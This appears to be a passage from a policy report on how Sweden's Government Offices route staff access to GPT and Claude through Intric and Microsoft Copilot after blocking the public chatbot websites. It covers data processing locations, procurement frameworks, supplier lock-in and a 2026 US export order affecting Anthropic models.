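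These rules depend on the workspace, so they protect the draft only if the official opens it in the right one. If an official with access to both pasted the fallback position into the press office's workspace, Intric could send it to Claude.

Next, Intric sends the prompt to the model through an API, along with the assistant's standing instructions and any relevant passages it finds in the organisation's documents. According to Intric's *Assistant* page, it does not pass on the user's name, email address, IP address or employer unless they appear in the message. This would protect an official who asked a general question about fishing law, but would do much less for the draft, whose text shows that it comes from Sweden.

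Intric states that its contracts forbid model providers to train on prompts and answers or to keep them once the answer has been delivered. Officials therefore get zero data retention without choosing any settings. A gateway is essentially the interface an API customer would otherwise have to build, sold together with the contracts.

Finally, the platform records the exchange. According to Intric's *Audit log*, the record includes every question, the model used and any attachments, but not a full copy of every document. The customer's administrators can search it by user and date, and can have conversations deleted automatically, for example after 7 or 30 days. If the draft leaked, the ministry could check who had sent it to a model and which company had received it.

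### Which companies receive prompts from Intric

Staff who "still have ChatGPT" through Intric probably have OpenAI's GPT models inside Intric's own interface, not the ChatGPT website.

OpenAI may not receive staff's prompts. Intric's *Language Models* gives OpenAI as an example of an outside provider, but Intric's April 2026 list of subprocessors does not include OpenAI. The list does include Microsoft's Irish company, for running language models in the EU. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, so Intric most likely gets them there.

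Anthropic appears in the list for models that run in the United States. Intric and Anthropic use the EU's standard contract clauses for the data transfer. Google's Irish company also runs models for Intric in the EU, and Google offers Claude, so the Government Offices might get Claude through Google instead. The route would determine whether the text of the fishing draft went to Anthropic in the United States or to Google in Europe.

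The other model providers in the list are European: Airon and Berget AI in Sweden, Verda in Finland and Mistral in France. The list varies with the models a customer uses. Intric's *Models* explains that administrators can see which company receives the data for each model, so the Government Offices know where their data goes. They have not published this, or which versions of GPT and Claude their staff can use.

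Intric advertised the contract as a choice for Swedish control. Its chief executive, David Wallén, said the Government Offices were responsible for information that could not be handled in systems where anyone but the Swedish state had "technical or legal control".

Intric's *GDPR* page makes a more limited claim, that the company uses no American subcontractors to run the platform, but that if a customer turns on an American model, that model's provider processes the data. An official who uses GPT or Claude through Intric therefore loses much of the protection from American law that Wallén was promoting.

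Wallén was also speaking for the seller. The principle would rule out Copilot for the same information if it were applied strictly. Nobody has reported that the Government Offices endorsed the principle.

### OpenAI's models inside Copilot

Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT models by default, as *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026) confirmed in June. An official whose browser is redirected from ChatGPT to Copilot will therefore probably still get answers from an OpenAI model.

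Microsoft can run these models on its own cloud, in which case OpenAI supplies the model but does not process officials' text. In July 2026 Microsoft made OpenAI a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot so that it could also offer models that OpenAI operates. Microsoft's stated reasons were flexibility and quicker access to new models.

According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the new option was off from 9 July and would turn on automatically on 24 July unless a customer's administrators objected. It is unclear whether that date applied to European customers. If it did, and the Government Offices did not object, OpenAI could have been processing some of their Copilot prompts when they blocked its website three months later. An organisation reviewing Copilot's security would probably have noticed the change, but might have accepted it because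 the prompts would still fall under its agreement with Microsoft.

### Anthropic's models inside Copilot

Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot under Anthropic's own commercial terms, which an administrator had to accept separately. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) criticised the lack of detail in audit records when Copilot's research tool used Claude, and suggested that Microsoft had rushed the feature out.

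Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor on 7 January 2026. Since then, Microsoft has applied its own product terms and data processing agreement to Claude in Copilot, so customers no longer need a contract with Anthropic. European customers who had accepted the earlier terms had to turn Claude on again under the new ones.

Microsoft excluded Claude from the EU Data Boundary and from its promises to process data in the customer's country. Berry noted that data sent to Claude leaves Microsoft's Azure cloud, although Microsoft's data protection terms still apply.

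Because of the exclusion, Microsoft left Claude off by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and the United Kingdom. Only a global administrator, who holds the most powerful role in a tenant, could turn it on. Staff with the full Microsoft 365 Copilot licence could then select Claude in the chat, according to itelio's *Anthropic Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The notice does not list this option for people without that licence, who probably include many of the officials redirected from the blocked websites.

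In spring 2026 Microsoft added a separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but its notices about the default are hard to reconcile. *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* announced that Claude would be on from 4 May, with processing outside the EU Data Boundary. A 30 April notice (Microsoft, 2026) described Claude as off by default in Europe for editing Word documents.

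According to Microsoft's help page, the setting is on by default for European tenants created after 25 March 2026, and administrators of older tenants need to look up their own default. The Government Offices' tenant is probably older, so the page does not show which default applied to it.

With the setting on, Copilot can use Claude without an official choosing it. Someone who asked Copilot to tidy a spreadsheet of quota figures in Excel could have sent the figures outside the boundary without knowing it. An administrator who had left the main Claude setting off could easily have missed this one.

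The change Lamanna announced, which brings Claude in Copilot into the EU Data Boundary, dates from November 2026, so it cannot explain a decision made in October. It removes the main drawback of Claude in Copilot for European customers, but moving the processing to Europe does not by itself turn the models on for any particular organisation.

The Government Offices have not published their Copilot settings. Claude was most likely off in their Copilot in October, because that was the main default in Europe and they had just tightened Copilot's security. But they could have assessed Claude and turned it on for some staff.

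### Four routes to the same models

The table compares the routes as of late October 2026. It assumes that officials used the blocked websites with personal accounts, and that the Government Offices have a business agreement with Microsoft for Copilot.

| Route | Who holds the contract | Where the model processes prompts | Who keeps the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude websites (blocked) | The official, with OpenAI or Anthropic | No guarantee of processing in Europe | The supplier, as the official's chat history |
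| Intric | The Government Offices, with Intric, which has contracts with the model providers | GPT probably in the EU; Claude in the US, or in the EU through Google | The Government Offices, in Intric |
| Copilot with an OpenAI model | The Government Offices, with Microsoft | Normally in the EU or EFTA if Microsoft runs the model; unclear if OpenAI does | The Government Offices, in their Microsoft tenant |
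| Copilot with an Anthropic model, if turned on | The Government Offices, with Microsoft | Outside the EU Data Boundary | The Government Offices, in their Microsoft tenant |

The three open routes send text to quite different places, but the employer has a contract and a log for each of them and has neither for the blocked websites. This fits Wettercrantz's objection to services "without agreements" better than it fits the journalists' concern about American data centres, particularly if the Claude that staff reach through Intric runs in the United States.

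The block therefore applied to one way of reaching the models, not to the models themselves. After another report of a Swedish authority stopping a language model, Christoffer Juhlin, a project manager at the Swedish research institute RISE, similarly argued that how an organisation uses a model deserves more attention than the model's country of origin.

### Whether the companies are acceptable too

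The Government Offices can accept a company's model without accepting the company as a supplier. If Microsoft runs the GPT models behind both Copilot and Intric, staff can use them without OpenAI seeing their prompts. In that case, the exceptions for these two tools would not show whether the Government Offices trust OpenAI with their documents.

The evidence may be stronger for Anthropic. If the Government Offices use Claude through Intric's direct arrangement, they have accepted that Anthropic receives their text in the United States. If they use Google's version instead, they may have avoided both Anthropic and OpenAI with equal care.

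Only some staff can use GPT and Claude in Intric, which also limits what can be inferred from their access. The Government Offices may allow the models for speeches and public reports but forbid them for negotiating papers. Or they may have given access only to staff who have had training, or to a small group testing the platform. The Government Offices have not rejected the models completely, but they may not trust them with everything an official might have pasted into the blocked websites.

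Intermediaries also add risks. If the Government Offices had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, their text would have gone to OpenAI and its subprocessors. With the cloud version of Intric, the text goes through Intric's software on GleSys's servers and then to a model provider, which may have subprocessors too. A fault at any of these companies could expose the fishing draft, and Swedish secrecy law requires the authority to consider the whole chain. Installing Intric on the Government Offices' own servers would remove GleSys from the chain but not the model provider.

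Extra functions can send data to more companies. Intric uses Linkup, a French company, for web searches, and does not list it as having zero data retention. If an official asked for recent news about the quota talks, Linkup could keep a record of the search even if the model provider deleted everything immediately.

The Government Offices also depend on Intric to enforce promises that other companies have made to it. If Anthropic kept a prompt that it should have deleted, Intric would normally have the contractual claim. Microsoft has the same role when Claude runs inside Copilot, but Intric is a young company with far less bargaining power.

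Still, these risks are an argument for buying directly from OpenAI or Anthropic under a business agreement, not for letting officials use personal accounts.

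## What the choice means for AI companies selling to European governments

OpenAI and Anthropic probably lost little money when the Government Offices blocked their websites, because the authority is fairly small and its staff presumably used the sites mostly as private customers. Who holds the government contract matters more commercially. Officials can still use GPT and Claude, but their employer buys access through Microsoft or Intric.

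The decision does not bind Swedish agencies, regions or municipalities, let alone other countries, so other suppliers should not infer too much from it. How an AI company should respond depends on which of the possible reasons explains the decision. A supplier can do something about a missing contract, but an advantage that Microsoft gets from its existing contracts would be harder to overcome. A turn towards European suppliers would hurt every American company, including Microsoft.

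### Four routes to a government's staff

An AI company can sign an agreement directly with the authority, sell through a national framework agreement, or supply its model to a large cloud company or a gateway platform. The table shows who normally controls what.

| Route | Customer relationship | Price | Data terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agreement | The AI company | The AI company, sometimes after negotiation | The AI company's standard terms, unless the authority negotiates others |
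| National framework | The reseller | The AI company's price plus the reseller's charge | Often the AI company's standard terms |
| Large cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | Usually the cloud company's terms |
| Gateway platform | The gateway company | The gateway company, which pays the model providers | The gateway company's terms, which depend on its contracts with model providers |

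A direct agreement gives the AI company the most control, but the company has to answer each authority's questions about security and law. If the purchase is large enough, the authority must run a procurement open to rival bids.

In Sweden, Kammarkollegiet, an agency that provides legal and financial services to the state, negotiates framework agreements for other authorities through its purchasing centre, Statens inköpscentral. According to Kammarkollegiet's *Vägledning för avrop från Programvaror och tjänster* (2025), an authority that wants software sends its request to every supplier on the relevant framework at the same time, and the suppliers compete for the contract.

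The suppliers on the licence framework are mostly resellers, such as Atea, Crayon and Dustin. OpenAI or Anthropic can sell through one of them without having its own place on the framework, if the reseller will offer its product and the product fits an authority's request.

The reseller is responsible for its subcontractors' work as if it were its own, but Kammarkollegiet does not count software makers as subcontractors. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the reseller's liability is capped at a quarter of the contract's average yearly value. On a three-year contract worth 3 million kronor, the cap would be 250,000 kronor a year, which would be little compensation if a government's negotiating position leaked.

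The authority can propose its own data processing agreement, but suppliers of standardised services often point to their standard terms instead. Buying ChatGPT Enterprise through a reseller might therefore not give a ministry better data protection than buying it from OpenAI.

The licence framework expires in February 2027. In August 2026 Kammarkollegiet chose seven of nine bidders for a new one (*Tilldelningsbeslut i upphandlingen Programvarulösningar och licenser*, 2026). The winners include Atea, Crayon, the consultancy Accenture and the IT company Telia Cygate, but none of the big AI model developers. Kammarkollegiet planned to sign after 24 August if nobody challenged the result.

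An AI company that sells through a large cloud company avoids most of this work, but the cloud company takes over the customer relationship. The cloud company usually sets the data terms too, though the model's developer can insist on its own. When Microsoft offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a preview of Copilot in June 2026, Anthropic's terms applied and Anthropic had to retain data, according to itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*. The model was off by default, and an authority that turned it on would have had to assess Anthropic's terms as well as Microsoft's.

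A gateway platform such as Intric offers models from several AI companies, and the customer can switch between them without changing its contract or retraining its staff. This makes it easier for an AI company to win a customer but also easier for that customer to replace it with a rival.

### How much of the obstacle is paperwork

Wettercrantz's objection to services "without agreements" suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could solve the problem by signing agreements. Even a company much smaller than Microsoft has agreed terms for the Swedish public sector.

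Adda, a purchasing body that mainly serves municipalities and regions, negotiates prices and terms directly with software makers through volume agreements, which public bodies can then choose to use. Adda's *Volymavtal för programvaror och molntjänster* (2023) is with Cleura, a Swedish cloud company. Google's cloud business signed Adda's *Volume Agreement for Software and Cloud Services* (2024).

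Such an agreement does not certify the supplier, as Adda's *Vägledning Volymavtal med Google Cloud EMEA Ltd* (2025) makes clear. Kammarkollegiet's volume agreement with Microsoft is not an approval either. According to Statens inköpscentral's *Vägledning Microsoft 2.1* (2026), each authority must analyse the risks, assess the consequences and calculate the costs before it decides whether it can store its information with a global cloud supplier. It must also check whether Microsoft's data processing terms are sufficient or need extra instructions.

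A supplier can provide a contract, technical documents and a list of subprocessors, but the authority has to decide what these documents mean for its own information.

Statens inköpscentral warns that Microsoft sometimes makes agreements with an authority's employees as private individuals, for example when they use an app. Such use would fall outside the authority's contract with Microsoft, much like an official's use of a personal ChatGPT account.

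Buying through the frameworks can also be difficult. Kammarkollegiet's *Programvaror och tjänster* (2022) estimated that the licence framework would generate 4 billion kronor in sales over 48 months. Its *Översyn Programvaror och tjänster* (2025) put suppliers' reported sales at only 529 million by the end of 2024, almost halfway through. A broader framework for software solutions had brought in 802 million, so some purchases may have gone there. But authorities told Kammarkollegiet that they sometimes struggled to choose the right framework and wanted an easier way to buy licences.

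OpenAI and Anthropic could still make an authority's decision easier by offering terms like those Microsoft, another large American supplier, accepted in its agreement with Kammarkollegiet. Under Kammarkollegiet's *Volymavtal för programvaror* (2024), Swedish law applies and disputes go to Swedish courts, starting with Stockholm District Court. Microsoft must also normally communicate with authorities in Swedish. A supplier without an office suite could accept the same terms.

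If paperwork was the main obstacle, a signed agreement might let staff use a business version of ChatGPT or Claude. The public websites might stay blocked, because officials could use personal accounts there.

### Microsoft's advantage as the existing supplier

The volume agreement gives Microsoft a head start with Swedish authorities. It covers all authorities under the government, probably including the Government Offices, but it does not show whether the Government Offices use it. Each authority signs its own contract with Microsoft under the agreed terms. The agreement runs from May 2024 to April 2027, but contracts signed under it can continue afterwards, and authorities can place new orders under them.

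Procurement rules may also help the existing supplier. Kammarkollegiet tells authorities to describe what they need without naming a product, except when they update or upgrade something they already have. An authority could perhaps present Copilot as an upgrade to its Microsoft licences, though this is debatable because the full version needs a separate licence. If the authority wanted a new AI assistant, it would have to describe the functions it needed, and Microsoft could bid alongside other suppliers.

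Microsoft can also cut prices for a whole group of customers. In February 2026, the monthly price of Microsoft 365 Copilot for Swedish educational institutions fell from SEK 320 to SEK 175 per user, according to Karolinska Institutet's *A new, lower price for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Licences for 5,100 employees, about as many as the Government Offices have, would cost SEK 10.7 million a year at the new price, compared with SEK 19.6 million at the old one.

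Swedish bargaining was probably not the main cause of the cut, although Karolinska Institutet attributes it to a new national agreement. Licensing School's *New Microsoft 365 Copilot offerings for education* reported that Microsoft would introduce an education version in December 2025 at $18 a month, 40 per cent below the $30 price for companies. A US university's price fell by the same percentage that month, from $360 to $216 a year, according to CU Anschutz's *Microsoft 365 Copilot License Price Drop* (2026). The Swedish cut was slightly larger, at 45 per cent.

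These figures are for educational institutions, so they do not show what the Government Offices pay. Swedish authorities, by contrast, probably now pay more for some cloud services, because Microsoft abolished its separate price levels for online services in autumn 2025. According to Statens inköpscentral, the authorities lost level D, which Microsoft used for its largest customers, and now get level A with a 10 per cent discount. If Microsoft can raise prices without losing many customers, it has a stronger position than a supplier that has to discount.

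Copilot Chat is the hardest product to compete with on price, because rivals have to persuade an authority to pay for an assistant when it already has a basic one at no extra charge.

Microsoft's rivals can offer discounts too. Min reports in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* that in August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to the entire US federal workforce for $1 for a year. Microsoft has also made offers to the US government, some of them for existing customers, according to Carahsoft's *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement*. But a first-year discount does not cover the cost of a security assessment, and the customer must consider the second year's price.

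The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), shows how quickly an existing supplier can reach many staff. It bought 32,000 Copilot licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. Simon Price, who directs its AI work, said the big advantage was being able to ask questions about internal information. That depends on Copilot already having access to the organisation's files.

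The 32,000 figure counts licences, not regular users, and the 50,000 figure was a plan. An earlier British government trial with 20,000 civil servants suggested that AI tools such as Copilot could save each of them nearly two weeks a year, and 82 per cent of participants did not want to go back to working without Copilot. That is good evidence that staff liked having an assistant, but it does not show that they preferred Copilot to ChatGPT or Claude.

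Microsoft can also add Copilot to agreements that governments renew anyway, as it did in Britain, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Microsoft rolls Copilot into latest five-year government pact*. Such renewals are routine. Britain's National Audit Office agreed to pay a Microsoft partner up to £6.6 million over three years to keep using Microsoft's software and cloud, according to its *CPT_25_48 Microsoft Enterprise Agreement* (2026). Iceland's central government awarded a similar licensing framework in May, according to TED's *Framework Agreement for Microsoft Volume Licensing Solutions for Central Government A1/A2 Entities* (2026). Both contracts keep Microsoft's systems in place, though neither shows that staff use Copilot.

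This advantage explains Copilot's position better than paperwork alone does, but Intric still won a contract with the Government Offices in July 2026. Microsoft has the most control over the email, files and accounts that an assistant works with, and much less over the choice of model. Kammarkollegiet warns authorities against contracts that create technical lock-in. It suggests an economic life of one to three years for some simpler software, and up to 10 or 15 years for large systems. The shorter period seems more sensible for AI assistants because they change so fast.

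### The American order of June 2026

European governments got a new reason to worry about American suppliers on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

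Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Since Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

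The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing wider access for its other American and foreign partners.

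A European ministry would have suffered little direct damage. It could have kept using an older Claude model, and it would hardly have built anything essential on a model that was three days old. But it would have lost the newer model without warning and through no fault of its own.

Buying through a cloud company would not have kept Fable 5 available, because Anthropic also had to restore access to it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A gateway platform could not have kept it available either, but it would have made switching to another model easier.

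Before this order, US export controls had mainly targeted AI chips and hardware, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. In a Swedish ministry, almost every user would be a foreign national under such an order.

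The order applied only to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Anthropic might therefore look like a riskier supplier than OpenAI or Microsoft, but Washington could restrict another American company's models in the same way, and Copilot relies on American models too. A European developer would be less exposed, though still at risk if it depends on American chips.

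### Whether governments are turning to European suppliers

Governments' purchases do not yet show a clear move towards European suppliers. The deals below are at different stages, and announcements often leave it unclear whether a government has only expressed interest or its staff already use the tool every day.

| Customer | AI supplier | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Anthropic | Memorandum signed in February 2025, with no commitment to buy |
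| British Ministry of Justice | OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 civil servants, announced in October 2025 |
| French armed forces ministry | Mistral | Framework agreement announced in January 2026 |
| Sweden's Government Offices | Intric | Contract announced in July 2026; some staff use the platform |
| HMRC | Microsoft | 32,000 licences bought and rollout begun |
| European Parliament | Anthropic, through Amazon | Used for its archive |

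The French armed forces' agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops its own models, best fits the idea that European governments are turning to European AI suppliers. But armed forces have unusually strong reasons to avoid foreign control, and a framework agreement does not show how much they will use the models. Britain has dealt with three American companies, and Sweden's Government Offices bought a Swedish platform through which some staff use American models.

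A European supplier can therefore win the contract while still using an American developer's model. That would threaten OpenAI and Anthropic less than a complete switch to Mistral, because they would lose the direct relationship with the customer but still earn money from its prompts.

European ownership would not by itself have satisfied Wettercrantz's stated condition. If an official opens a personal account with Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, the employer has no agreement with Mistral either. In August 2025 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said that he often used ChatGPT and also used Le Chat, and that his colleagues used AI in their daily work. Min reported that the remark caused a backlash, and that Kristersson's press secretary said no security-sensitive information ended up in the tools. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the Government Offices have blocked Le Chat.

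EU policy encourages European control, but mostly without forbidding American products. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million for sovereign cloud services, meaning services under European control. It published criteria for judging bidders, including how far they could be subject to foreign law. The tender covers purchases by EU institutions, so it does not determine which assistant a Swedish ministry buys, but national buyers could use the same criteria.

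Older commitments have had a limited effect. In 2017 EU ministers declared that public bodies should use more open-source software and open standards, partly to avoid being locked in to one supplier. Kammarkollegiet's rules reflect this by letting an authority require a particular open-source program by name, provided that any supplier can use it free of charge, which the authority cannot normally do with a proprietary product. This could help Mistral, which has released some of its models under open-source licences, although an authority would still need someone to run them and build an interface for its staff.

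Sweden's block is not evidence that governments are turning to European AI suppliers. If the Government Offices had wanted to depend less on American companies, redirecting staff to Intric, a European supplier, would have made more sense than redirecting them to Copilot.

### Other governments' rules for staff

Governments, including Sweden's neighbours, have not settled on a common approach to staff chatbots. *Sverige blokkerer ChatGPT og Claude i departementene* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that Norway's rules were still unclear in early November 2026. The Norwegian authorities may have a rule they have not explained, or they may leave the decision to each ministry.

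HMRC required employees to complete a 90-minute Copilot course before they could get a licence, and more than 2,000 did so in the first 24 hours. Price acknowledged that some colleagues objected to AI in principle or cited cases where people had used it for unsuitable tasks. A course can reduce careless use of an approved tool, but it does not by itself stop anyone from opening an unapproved one. The HMRC rollout is also weak evidence of what other British departments allow.

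The European Commission faces a similar problem and built its own tool, GPT@EC. It introduced the tool in 2024, initially as an experiment, to help staff draft and summarise documents. Officials use the models through their employer's own system, as they do with Intric in Sweden.

An AI company selling to all of these customers needs more than one offer. HMRC wanted an assistant that worked with its existing files, while an employer with its own platform mainly needs models it can connect to. In Norway, a supplier would first have to find out who decides.
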